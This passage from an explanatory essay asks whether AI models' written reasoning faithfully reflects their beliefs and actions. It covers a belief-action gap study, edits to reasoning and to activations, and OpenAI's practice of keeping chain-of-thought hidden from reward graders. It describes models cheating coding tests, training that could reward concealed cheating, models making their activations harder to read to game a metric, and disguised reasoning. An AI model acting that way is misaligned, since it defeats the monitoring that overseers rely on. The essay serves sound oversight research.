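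The second half of that conclusion is sound, but the loss of precision could explain part of the fall in R. In the corridor example, the model makes the same move with the same values in both rows, and R drops from 2.4 to 0.6 only because the belief is vaguer. A vague belief makes every move look about equally good, so no move can depart far from that belief. I rises at the same time, as it did in the experiment. To separate the two effects, researchers could score the moves from before and after reasoning against the same fixed belief and values.

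Another problem is that Okcu and colleagues inferred the values from the model's own moves. They assumed that the model is more likely to make moves that lead to states it values, then found the values that best fit its moves. If a model keeps walking towards a corner for no good reason, this method assigns the corner a high value, and the gap shrinks. A trained habit could therefore look like a preference. The researchers also fitted the values separately before and after reasoning. On unfamiliar states, the fitted values predicted only 29.2 per cent of moves before reasoning and 45.2 per cent after it, compared with 25 per cent for guessing among four moves. The "before" values in particular are therefore a rough guide to what the model wanted. The results also come from one model in one maze.

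The researchers also edited the model's reasoning and activations to find out what it uses to choose a move. In one experiment, they stopped the model partway through its reasoning and added a sentence saying that its second choice was correct. When the model had given its first choice a probability below 0.7, it always switched to the second. When that probability was at least 0.95, it still switched in 62.5 per cent of cases. Adding a neutral sentence changed its preference only 9.6 per cent of the time.

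Editing the activations had much less effect. The researchers could use activations from the last dozen tokens of reasoning to predict fairly well how settled the model's choice was. But pushing those activations in a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in only 3.6 per cent of cases, the same rate as pushing them in a random direction. Replacing all the activations over those tokens with ones from another decision produced the other decision's move in 20.8 per cent of cases.

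The contrast shows that text in the rationale strongly influences the next move, but it is weaker evidence about belief, because the added sentence told the model what to do. To test a belief, the researchers could instead insert a claim about the maze, such as that the cell above is a wall, and see whether the model replans. As Okcu and colleagues acknowledge, the weak effect of the activation edits doesn't show that the model ignores what those activations contain. Moreover, they had decoded how settled the choice was, and the model may store that separately from which move to make.

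Comparing a rationale's conclusion with the action can be misleading, because the model may have made its choice before it wrote the conclusion. The model's preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through its reasoning. In nearly all of the 753 decisions where the rationale stated a clear conclusion, the preference had settled before that conclusion appeared, usually by several hundred tokens.

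Training can corrupt internal measurements just as it can corrupt behavioural ones. If a developer rewarded a model for a small belief-action gap, the model could earn the reward by making its activations harder to read, since vague estimates lower the measured gap. The measurement stays useful only while developers don't use it in training.

### Leaving the rationale out of training

Developers can protect a source of evidence before training by keeping it out of the reward. OpenAI applies this idea to models' step-by-step reasoning, which it monitors for signs of misbehaviour. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published in September 2026, offers early guidelines for the evidence that developers should assemble before continuing a large reinforcement-learning run. One guideline is that automated graders should not be able to see a model's reasoning, according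 to The Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

Suppose 10 of 100 successful outputs passed a coding test by cheating, and their rationales admit it. A grader that reads the rationales can withhold reward from those ten. Training then makes cheating less likely, but it also favours any output that cheats without admitting it. If the grader sees only the code, omitting the admission earns no extra reward, and a separate monitor can still check the rationales for it.

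Hiding the rationale from graders removes the direct reward for how the reasoning looks. Training still affects the rationale, because the reward applies to the whole output, and developers may also have shaped rationales earlier by supervised fine-tuning. Agreement between the rationale and the action is therefore better evidence than it would be if the model had been trained to make them match, but weaker than if training had never affected the rationale.

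Keeping graders from seeing rationales can be difficult. Graders accidentally saw them during some of the training of recent OpenAI models. In Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, an outside reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of the evidence that this had not made the models harder to monitor.

Models also seem to have little deliberate control over their reasoning text. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* (2026) describes tests in which models had to reason under a restriction, such as working through a genetics question without using the word "chromosome". Across more than 13 models, success ranged from 0.1 to 36.1 per cent, and most scored below 10. When the restriction applied to their final answers instead, success ranged from 37.8 to 69.3 per cent. These results make it less likely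 that a model is disguising its reasoning on purpose. They are weaker evidence about what would happen if graders saw the rationales, because a reward can change how a model writes even if the model can't make the same change on request.

The practice has drawbacks. A developer who follows it strictly can't reward agreement between a model's rationale and its action. Without that reward, a driving model like Alpamayo-R1 may follow its own plans less often. The grader also can't distinguish a sound solution from a lucky one when both end in the right answer.

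In a statement quoted in *OpenAI's myopia keeps causing alignment problems*, OpenAI explained that keeping a model's reasoning free so that it can be monitored means not training it to comply with policy or suit users' preferences. OpenAI did not want to show users reasoning that might break its rules, so users can't check the model's actions against its full reasoning themselves.

Protecting the rationales also takes time. OpenAI writes in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that during training it evaluates how well monitors can detect bad behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. It also writes that its safety requirements as a whole slow its releases, but does not say how much of the delay comes from protecting the rationales.

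A developer who needs the match reward for one task could use it only there and leave the rationales ungraded in all others. A driving model, for example, would learn to follow its plans on the road, and its rationales in other tasks would remain available for testing. But the same weights produce both, so a habit of writing easily matched plans could carry over to the other tasks. To check for this, the developer would have to compare the model's rationales in those tasks before and after the driving training.
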